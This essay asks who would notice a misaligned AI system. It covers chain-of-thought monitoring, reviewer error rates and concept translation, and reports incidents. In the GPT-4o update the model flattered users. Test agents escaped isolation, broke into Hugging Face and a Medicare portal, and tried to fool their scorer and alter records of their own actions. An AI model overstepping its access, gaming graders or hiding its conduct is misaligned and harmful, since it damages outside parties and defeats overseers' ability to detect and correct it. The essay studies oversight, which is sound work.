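# Who would notice a misaligned AI, and can people tell when its reasoning departs from theirs?

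## What would there be to notice?

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims, or acts on standards, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers and others check for this by testing a system before release, watching it while it runs and investigating after something has gone wrong. This work is commonly called oversight. Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text by calculating with billions of numbers. An automatic training process adjusts those numbers until the output scores well, so developers do not choose them one by one. Many of these models also work as agents, which run code, send messages and change files as well as answering questions.

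People can't look up the rules that such a model follows, because nobody wrote them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an association of AI developers, calls this the "black box" problem, in which people can see the final output but often cannot understand the reasoning behind it. Whether anyone would notice a misaligned system therefore depends on what has gone wrong and who has access to the evidence it leaves.

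### Concepts, methods and aims

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model may differ from the bank's loan officers in its concepts, its method or its aim. A *concept* is a distinction that a person or a model draws and uses in reasoning; in a model it is usually a pattern in the numbers that the model computes. The model might sort applicants by a rhythm in their spending that loan officers have no word for. The method is the series of steps from the application to the decision. An officer works down a checklist, while the model might compare the applicant with a hundred thousand earlier ones at once. As for the aim, the bank wants loans that customers will repay, but the model might instead favour whatever makes this quarter's lending figures look good.

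Only the difference in aim is misalignment. If the spending rhythm does predict repayment, the bank is no worse off for lacking a name for it. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday parallel. What looks red to one person may look green to another, but they can still talk and work together without trouble as long as both find red closer to purple than to green. The paper makes a more guarded claim about AI, that a system can do well on a single task without representing things as people do, but systems that do well across many different tasks tend to represent things more as people do. An unfamiliar concept therefore does not prove that a system is faulty, but it is a reason to check the system on cases unlike those it has handled well. It also makes faults harder to find. If the spending rhythm happens to track applicants' ethnicity, for example,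 loan officers who cannot see the pattern will not be able to object to it.

Many faults have nothing to do with an AI's aims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) trace accidental harm from AI systems to two sources, pursuit of the wrong goal and unreliable performance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) expresses a similar distinction as a formula, error = bias² + variance. A model that picks option C every time when the right answer is A shows pure bias. The more its picks vary between attempts, the larger variance's share of the total error, a share the paper calls error-incoherence. The paper treats errors dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and likens errors dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

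We would expect consistent errors from a model with the wrong objective, but ignorance produces them too. A model that learned an outdated tax rule will make the same mistake every time, even while pursuing the aim the bank gave it.

### Why matching answers prove little

Galileo held that the sun was at the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII held that the earth was. One way to measure their disagreement is to take the probability that each man gave to the statement "the sun is at the centre" and subtract one from the other. Oktar and colleagues call this divergence, and they point out how badly it can mislead. The early sun-centred and earth-centred models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Someone who asked the two men only about things visible from earth, such as whether there would be a solar eclipse on a certain date, would have found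 them in agreement and might have concluded that they shared a picture of the heavens. (Oktar and colleagues' term for a difference between such pictures is "representational misalignment", which is a separate matter from the wrong aims that make an AI system misaligned.)

More observations would not necessarily have helped. The stars look the same size all year round, and both sides took this as confirmation. Believers in a central earth thought the stars were always equally far away, while believers in a central sun thought they were too distant to change visibly as the earth moved. The cycles of Venus were more useful because the two models predicted different things about them. To choose a question that separates two models in this way, a checker must already have some idea of what the rival picture might be.

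The same is true of aims. A model that aims to be accurate and one that aims to please its grader will give the same answers wherever the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Their answers will differ only where the grader can't, and there nobody is well placed to notice. The words "even when unmonitored" therefore matter in the description of aligned systems in *The cognitive science of AI alignment* as acting consistently with human values.

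Training can make the problem worse. Developers commonly reward a model for outputs that human raters prefer, which brings its answers closer to human judgments. Oktar and colleagues worry that this removes visible disagreements that could have helped an observer infer a hidden one. They cite an experiment on ambiguous crime stories in which language models consistently picked the suspect from the stereotyped group, then justified the choice with irrelevant details, even though such models learn in training to denounce racism. This is evidence that a model can give polite answers and still have biased associations, but it does not establish how often training hides something worse.

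### Three kinds of evidence

The most accessible evidence is a system's output: its answers, the code it runs, and the files it changes. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, an overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists messages between AI systems as a separate source, but for an observer they are another kind of output. The institute interviewed 25 experts for the report behind that overview. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a summary of the report, describes watching actions alone as a baseline that is adequate for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. That condition holds for deleting a customer database but not for refusing a loan.

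A second kind of evidence comes from the *chain of thought*, the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this text can be informative. First, nearly all leading models are Transformers, and in a Transformer any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text at some point, so on hard problems the text works as the model's memory. Second, developers who reward only the final result put no direct pressure on the text, so it may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. The paper does not claim that all the reasoning appears in the text, and a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating part of the computation stays inside the model.

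A chain of thought is *legible* if a person can understand it, and *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer. If the bank's model writes "income too low for this debt, refuse" when the applicant's postcode determined the decision, its reasoning is legible but unfaithful. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that legible reasoning can also be confused or wrong, and that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's inner computation as reasoning.

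For that reason, some researchers have turned to *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the evidence a system leaves, such as its actions and chain of thought. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, treats it as a property that makes some systems easier to monitor than others. As Emmons and colleagues note, it also depends on who or what does the monitoring. An incomplete chain of thought can still be enough to reveal misbehaviour. If a model writes "I will lie to the customer about the fees", an observer can detect the planned lie, however much else the model leaves out.

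Finally, there are the *internals*, the numbers inside the model. Training sets the weights, and the model uses them to compute new activations for each piece of text. The model reaches its answer entirely through these numbers, but they come without labels. According to Taylor, developers have begun to use simple tools on them, such as probes (small classifiers that read one property from the activations), in some products, while the more ambitious methods remain experimental.

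### Five observers

Few of the people and systems in a position to notice anything have all of this evidence before them. The usual situation, with exceptions for models whose weights anyone can download, is roughly this:

| Observer | Outputs and actions | Chain of thought | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Their own exchanges | Often only a summary | No |
| Developers | Whatever they log | Yes | Yes |
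| Outside auditors | Responses to their tests | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Other AI systems | Whatever their operator passes on | Often | If their operator arranges it |
| Affected third parties | The consequences | No | No |

Users are numerous and know their own questions best, but they seldom see the full chain of thought, and this is partly deliberate. Korbak and colleagues consider letting users read it so that they could report problems, but fear that companies would then be pressured to train the text to "look safe", which would ruin it as evidence for everyone. They make no recommendation either way. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to publish the text, refrains from recommending disclosure for the same reason. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for companies, and it leaves users relying on someone else to read the reasoning.

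That someone is primarily the developer, who can see everything in the table except some of the consequences. But a developer with this access may still not be sceptical. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink inside companies and to pressure on safety teams to sign off early so that a release isn't delayed.

Outside auditors are freer of such pressures but see much less. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access as of December 2025. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can question the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access gives a full view of them and lets the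 evaluator retrain the model for a test. Outside evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Agents produce more text than people can read, so AI systems now do much of the monitoring. METR reports that companies, third-party organisations and governments already use them this way. The monitor reads another model's actions, and often its chain of thought, and flags what looks suspicious for blocking or closer review.

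People who are affected by a system but don't use it have the least information about it. An applicant whom the bank turns down gets a letter and never deals with the model. Brundage and colleagues write that people outside AI companies, including users, investors and policymakers, bear the results of systems that they have "little ability to scrutinize or contest". The applicant has even less ability to do so than those groups. But because the decision harms the applicant, they have a reason to look into it that nobody else has.

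### Misses and false alarms

Any of these observers can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a fault the checker passes as sound, and a *false alarm* is sound work the checker flags as faulty. For tests of dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues use the statistical terms "false negative" for a dangerous capability that goes undetected and "false positive" for an overestimate of what the model can do.

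How the two add up is easy to misjudge. Suppose that a model gives 10,000 answers and that 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of the remaining 9,900. That makes 60 true flags, 495 false alarms and 40 misses. Of the 555 flags only 60 are real, or about 11%. The reviewer judges 95% of the sound answers correctly, which seems respectable, and almost nine flags in ten are still false, because sound answers outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of sound answers that the reviewer flags, then

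share of flags that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 10 of the 10,000 answers were wrong instead of 100, the same reviewer would raise 6 true flags and about 500 false ones, so only about 1% of the flags would be correct. If misaligned behaviour is rare, searching for it is more like this second case.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues observe that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when having the model try again takes few resources. False alarms are a bigger problem if an engineer has to spend an hour on every flag.

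The 40 misses are the harder problem. The reviewer cannot count them because they are among the 9,445 answers it passed and look just like the others. Measuring the 60% catch rate requires somebody who already knows which answers are wrong, for instance because they planted the errors. The calculation also uses a fixed catch rate, but Korbak and colleagues say the most serious risks may come from a human attacker or a misaligned agent that is trying to evade the monitor. A rate measured on unintentional errors is a poor guide to how well the reviewer would catch deliberate evasion.

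### Knowing what is wrong

Even when a flag is correct, its reader learns only that something is wrong, which can be far from understanding the fault. For example, many children think blood circulation involves just the heart and the body, with no special role for the lungs. Oktar and colleagues mention research showing that teachers are better at catching a false statement about the blood's route than at recognising that the child's whole understanding of circulation leaves out the lungs. If a teacher corrects only the statement, the child still has the same misunderstanding.

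Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant with an excellent record and somebody notices. The refusal may have been a random error, which a second run would correct. It may also have come from a concept that serves as a proxy for something the law forbids the bank to consider, or from an aim the bank never set. In either of those cases, a second run would repeat the refusal. The decision looks the same in all three cases. Oktar and colleagues argue that one judgment can be enough to show a divergence, but that inferring a different representation requires at least a systematic pattern of differences over a range of judgments. Variance also cannot show up in a single attempt. The applicant, who has only the refusal letter, can suspect that the decision was wrong but cannot find out why. The developer could rerun the case a thousand times and examine the model's internals, but has no reason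 to do so unless it hears about the refusal.

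## Who noticed in the cases that have come to light?

Developers do sometimes hear from the people their systems affect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter people. This was less serious than the break-ins of 2026, but OpenAI published an unusually full account of who had looked at the model and what each of them had seen.

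### The flattering update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the model was behaving in a way its developer had rejected.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on prepared sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and tracked their ratings and usage, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. They were more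 worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, adds that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good test results and user data, and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become too eager to please. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage data, user feedback and other internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

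Users approved of the model in the trial and then complained about it, probably partly because of what the trial recorded: thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Someone who gets a warm reply to one question has little reason to press thumbs-down. The flattery is easier to see once the model has praised several bad ideas in a row, or once people compare their conversations. ChatGPT's large audience also made the flattery more likely to be noticed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put that audience at 500 million people a week.

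The trial also relied on users' approval, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to seek that approval. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

GPT-4o does not write a chain of thought before it answers, so there was no reasoning to read. The expert testers noticed first, if a feeling that something is off counts as noticing. But they couldn't say what was wrong, and OpenAI's measurements suggested that the model was fine.

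### Three signs before an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents still exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

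The attack took place from July 11 to July 13. In its technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI describes three earlier occasions on which its own staff had seen part of the problem:

- Around May 26, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board, as well as some forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
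- On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and made it unavailable. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, brought up a rebuilt version and blocked the route the agents had used.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

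People at OpenAI had noticed the conduct more than once, but according to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' description is more accurate, at least for June 27, when responders knew both that the agents were communicating and that they were using the shared service to get further into the network.

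The response was probably weak partly because the test asked the agents to hack. An agent that attacks the systems around the test looks much like one doing its assigned work, and the difference is which machine it attacks. After the outage, staff sensibly repaired the vulnerable software and reported the flaw to its maker, but these fixes didn't change the agents or the impossible tasks many of them had been given.

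### The victim saw it first

Hugging Face noticed the break-in about two days after it began. The agents first extracted confidential data early on Saturday, July 11, and Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on Monday, July 13. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company explains that it uses a language model to pick out real signals from the daily noise in its security records. It detected the intrusion from several such signals taken together. It then used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

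Hugging Face investigated the attack well, but identified it only as an intrusion. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it. The disclosure says it could have been a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or a freely downloadable model without any. Both explanations imply that an attacker chose the model. The disclosure does not mention the possibility that a model had escaped from a developer's own test.

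OpenAI didn't suspect it either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert because agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, but nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. By then nine days had passed since the first break-in and four since Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face might eventually have used the server name to trace the attack without help.

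In one sense the agents themselves noticed first. In many chains of thought, they acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent classed the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. When Wijk and colleagues had an AI system search all the transcripts, it found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did. Some of these agents treated reporting as someone else's job, while others saw no obvious way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one of them wrote. Hundreds of agents had a close view of the attack and none of them told a person about it, so AI systems working side by side may not serve as extra observers.

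### Reading the reasoning afterwards

OpenAI had the agents' chains of thought, but nobody was reading them. The company's existing monitoring of such text had concentrated on models that its staff used for coding, rather than on research runs like these. The text was often incriminating, and OpenAI says that the models were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the automated grader. Future models may not write their reasoning so openly.

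When people did read it, they learned things that the actions alone left unclear, such as the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that went looking for solutions to steal, but Wijk and colleagues found that most seemed to want to understand the scorer, the program that marked their answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce the answers that the test required. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to find out how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not read those records, so the agents could have passed by just handing in the answers.

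The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most agents were counted under both. When asked for the main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

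At least a fifth of the agents in the sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' chains of thought showed that they were always trying to deceive the imagined scorer. Without that reasoning, an investigator might well have thought they were trying to hide the attack from OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people, although they caution that their search could have missed stronger examples.

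In about 7% of the transcripts, agents succeeded in replacing or altering the recorded result of a command, apparently as small tests of the technique. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts that the investigators received. The agents made little effort to alter their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. So at some points in these transcripts, the written reasoning was a better guide to what an agent had done than the record of its actions.

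OpenAI also reviewed the training of the models involved. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one run, attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure also increased, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. One agent was told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded it for a perfect answer. OpenAI identified these patterns when it investigated after the attack, though the chains of thought that revealed them were produced during training.

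Wijk and colleagues reviewed around 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of words or word-fragments long, and short excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so the researchers relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers caught a number of errors in it and expect that others remain. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have spotted them.

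OpenAI says that the monitor it now runs on chains of thought would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how explicit the agents' chains of thought were. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on a system it had expanded after learning what to look for, and without a false-alarm figure it is hard to judge whether the page would have stood out among all the others. A page would also not have been enough by itself. An alert did reach people on June 27, and they let the run continue.

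A change in the rules for responders may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If false alarms are frequent, the rule will disrupt a lot of work, and the people whose work is disrupted will be under pressure to relax it.

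Some evidence suggests that nobody needed to read the agents' reasoning to see that something was wrong. OpenAI offers its customers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Breaking into another company's servers is easy to recognize as misconduct from the actions alone. The reasoning was more useful for working out why hundreds of agents had done it.

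### An email about Medicare

In the Medicare case, by contrast, the developer found out first and told the victim. On June 18, 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not open to the public. The website held no individual patient or financial data.

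Nobody at OpenAI noticed for about eight weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post compiled from press reports and OpenAI's statement, dates the discovery to mid-August, when OpenAI was reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told ITPro that it found the access while looking for misaligned activity. The company might not have done this review if the attack in July had not happened.

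It is less clear whether the chain of thought helped. OpenAI's technical report describes large reviews of past runs in which staff examined reasoning, actions and final outputs together, and the Medicare discovery came out of work of this general kind. However, the statement to ITPro mentions only the activity. If the reasoning was available, nobody read it in time to stop the agent. Afterwards OpenAI could explain that the agent had been looking for answers to questions about Australia, though it might have learned this from the wording of the task.

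The Australian government site also had evidence of the intrusion. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the system repeatedly refused the agent access before the agent found a way round. A record of those refusals might have alerted somebody, but it could easily have been missed, because public websites turn away many automated requests and the agent left after taking statistics. By contrast, hundreds of agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend.

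OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, nearly four weeks after the discovery and 84 days after the access. It sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. According to Bot Mutiny, staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. They informed Australia's cyber-intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. OpenAI attributed its delay to validating and investigating the facts, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

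Checking the facts is reasonable, but a company can notify the victim while it does so. In July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the credentials, when its investigation had barely begun. It needed something from Hugging Face, and the break-in was already public. In the Medicare case, OpenAI needed nothing from the government, the incident was not public, and the government had no way of knowing there was anything to ask about.

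### Three cases known mainly by their dates

Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that its models had committed breaches during evaluations dating back to April, three to four months earlier. A gap like this may mean that nobody looked, or that the company knew for part of the time and was still investigating. The 84-day Medicare delay involved both.

In the second case, Google's model Gemini gained access by itself to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, according to bzh.life. Official confirmation came in September, after a press report. The reporters could have learned of the incident from Google, one of the three companies or somebody else, so the order of events doesn't show who first noticed that the test had gone wrong.

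The dates don't show, in either case, whether anyone read the models' reasoning while the tests were running. The public timeline would be the same whether a developer had read it promptly and said nothing or had never read it.

The last case is from the UK AI Security Institute's own test runs of July 25–28, 2026. A model submitted code to a software project, and a human maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts, rejected it. The delay was by far the shortest of the three. This is also a different kind of noticing, because a maintainer can reject code for being faulty, unnecessary or unexplained without reading the model's chain of thought or judging its intentions. The check works because code cannot enter the project until somebody approves it, whereas nobody had to approve the agent's access to the data in the Medicare portal.

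### What the delays leave out

In the table, a dash marks what the dates of disclosure leave open.

| Case | Date of the conduct | First to notice | Evidence used | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | From April 24, 2025 | Expert testers felt something was off; users identified the flattery | Conversations with the model | About 3 days from rollout until OpenAI recognised the fault |
| Hugging Face attack | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face | Security records sorted by a language model | About 2 days; 9 days until OpenAI linked it to its agents |
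| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | OpenAI | Review of past training and evaluation runs | About 8 weeks; 84 days until OpenAI told the government |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April 2026 | – | – | 3 to 4 months until disclosure |
| Gemini test | May 2026 | – | – | 3 to 5 months until confirmation |
| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | July 25–28, 2026 | A human maintainer | The submitted code | Within days |

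This table can't give a detection rate because it includes only the six cases that somebody noticed. Nobody can count the cases that were missed, so the total could be six or six hundred.

The delays are also misleading, because a case enters the table only after someone notices it. Suppose ten incidents happen at the start of every month for a year, and people notice five of each month's ten after one month and the other five after twelve. At the end of the year, an observer can list all 60 of the quick cases but only the five slow ones from January. The average delay on that list is (60 × 1 + 5 × 12) / 65, or about 1.8 months. The true average is 6.5 months, and 55 incidents are missing. The distortion is worst for recent conduct, which makes up nearly all of the table.

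The rows are not independent either. The Hugging Face attack prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare access, and ITPro reports that OpenAI had revealed six other instances of misaligned behaviour the week before its article. This cluster may reflect increased searching as much as increased misconduct. OpenAI also says that hindsight has made its reviews better at finding the types of behaviour that occurred in the Hugging Face incident. Those reviews will tend to find more cases like it, and may miss very different behaviour, such as a model quietly skewing loan decisions.

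Some cases also never become public even though somebody noticed them. A developer may find a fault in a test, correct it and never mention it, which would make developers look less watchful than they are. A developer may also keep quiet about a fault because it is embarrassing, and the public can't tell which reason explains the silence. Outside victims have their own reasons to speak, as Hugging Face did, but only once they know that something has happened to them.

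A list of known cases made on August 1, 2026 would have included neither the Medicare access nor a confirmed Gemini case, though the first had happened more than six weeks earlier and the second at least two months earlier. Anthropic's disclosure covers evaluations going back to April, although bzh.life calls the Gemini test the first known case of a model breaking out of a controlled test and into real systems.

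## Do AI systems use concepts that people lack?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about scorers, credentials and cheating, and the investigators had words for all of these, but nobody has a word for the loan model's spending rhythm. Researchers disagree about how much real AI systems rely on concepts that people have no words for, and whether people could ever learn them.

### Would a machine's concepts translate?

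Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. One reason he gives in *AGI Ruin*, a MIRI essay last updated in 2025, is that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret, but he expects that even someone who could see from them what the language model GPT-3 was thinking would find very little that translates into human thought.

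In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the question of whether AI systems use concepts that people lack. Wentworth favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world pushes different learners towards the same concepts. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

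If the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a reliable and fairly short counterpart inside a capable AI. If it fails badly, Wentworth expects people who try to read a model's internals to find weak correlations that break down in new situations, and better tools would not fix this.

Yudkowsky's reply to the post is milder than his essay. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", because easiness isn't a property of the environment and an AI that has nothing like effort may have no use for the idea. He puts human values in this group, along with an AI's willingness to accept correction. But it is hard to say which concepts belong in this group. When someone in the discussion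 offered "marriage" as a concept outside it, another commenter pointed out that people disagree about whether a couple was ever married, depending on how much weight they give to religion and law.

With this qualification, finding a readable concept of an electron inside an AI no longer counts against Yudkowsky's claim. To challenge it, a researcher would have to find a concept like honesty and check that it still works in unfamiliar situations.

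Joe Carlsmith thinks AI systems are likely to have such concepts, but for a different reason from Wentworth's. In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he points out that current models start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, and that to make sense of it they have to grasp early on what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness". He adds that interpretability researchers often find representations that people can recognise, but concedes that this evidence has serious selection effects. Researchers find what they know how to look for, so their successes are weak evidence about what else is in the model.

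Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, doesn't claim that a model which understands honesty will be honest. He finds it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives, which he thinks would make their behaviour harder to predict. But he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal. As far as anyone can tell, the later Hugging Face attack didn't involve a strange goal either, since most people would recognise the desire to fool an examiner.

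### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth's hypothesis raises the question of which concepts should carry over from one mind to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) answer it with a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Suppose Alice and Bob observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and make identical predictions about them. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with their own hidden variable, which stands in for a concept. Alice wants to be certain that her variable, Λ, can be worked out from Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

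She can be certain if Λ meets two conditions. The first is mediation: given Λ, one observation carries no further information about the other, so that

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The other condition is redundancy, which means that each observation is enough by itself to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, at least approximately. Two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so Alice can work it out from either one. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in the other.

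Bob's variable has to explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must capture any information that the two observations share. Alice's variable, Λ, can be read from either observation, which makes it part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Alice can have this guarantee only if Λ is redundant, meaning that it can be read from either observation. Bob is free to use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so each observation alone must reveal Λ.

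For example, suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Unless the bias is very slight, either batch is enough to tell whether the coin favours heads, so any complete explanation of the flips will contain that fact. But neither batch is enough to determine the bias to six decimal places, so even if Alice has a concept of that exact number, she has no guarantee that Bob's variable contains it.

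In the bank's case, the spending rhythm is a good candidate for translation if any single month of an applicant's statements reveals it. The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation if the model instead adds up weak signals from thousands of transactions and no part of the record reveals the total.

The theorem is also of limited use for oversight because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions, whereas a bank would buy a model because it predicts repayment better than the loan officers do. And when Bob's variable "determines" Alice's, it contains the information needed to work out Alice's, but the calculation could be far too long for any person to carry out. Wentworth and Lorell do not claim that the theorem shows convergence in practice. For that they point to observations, such as babies learning new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless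 the babies had already picked out most of the things that words refer to.

### What AlphaZero knew

Carlsmith's argument depends on human text, so a system trained without any is a useful test of Wentworth's. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the program's activations. This is decent evidence for natural abstraction, although chess is an easy case. People developed those concepts because they help to win, and AlphaZero was trained to win the same game.

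Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the other direction, ones that AlphaZero had and people did not. AlphaZero chooses a move by following many possible lines of play and comparing how they turn out. The researchers paired each line that it preferred with one that it had considered and rated worse. They then searched for a direction in the activations along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

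minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations t moves into the preferred line and the worse one, and the direction v represents the concept. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Making it small tends to set most entries to zero, so that v depends on only a few of the activations. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They supplied no human labels. To focus on ideas AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.

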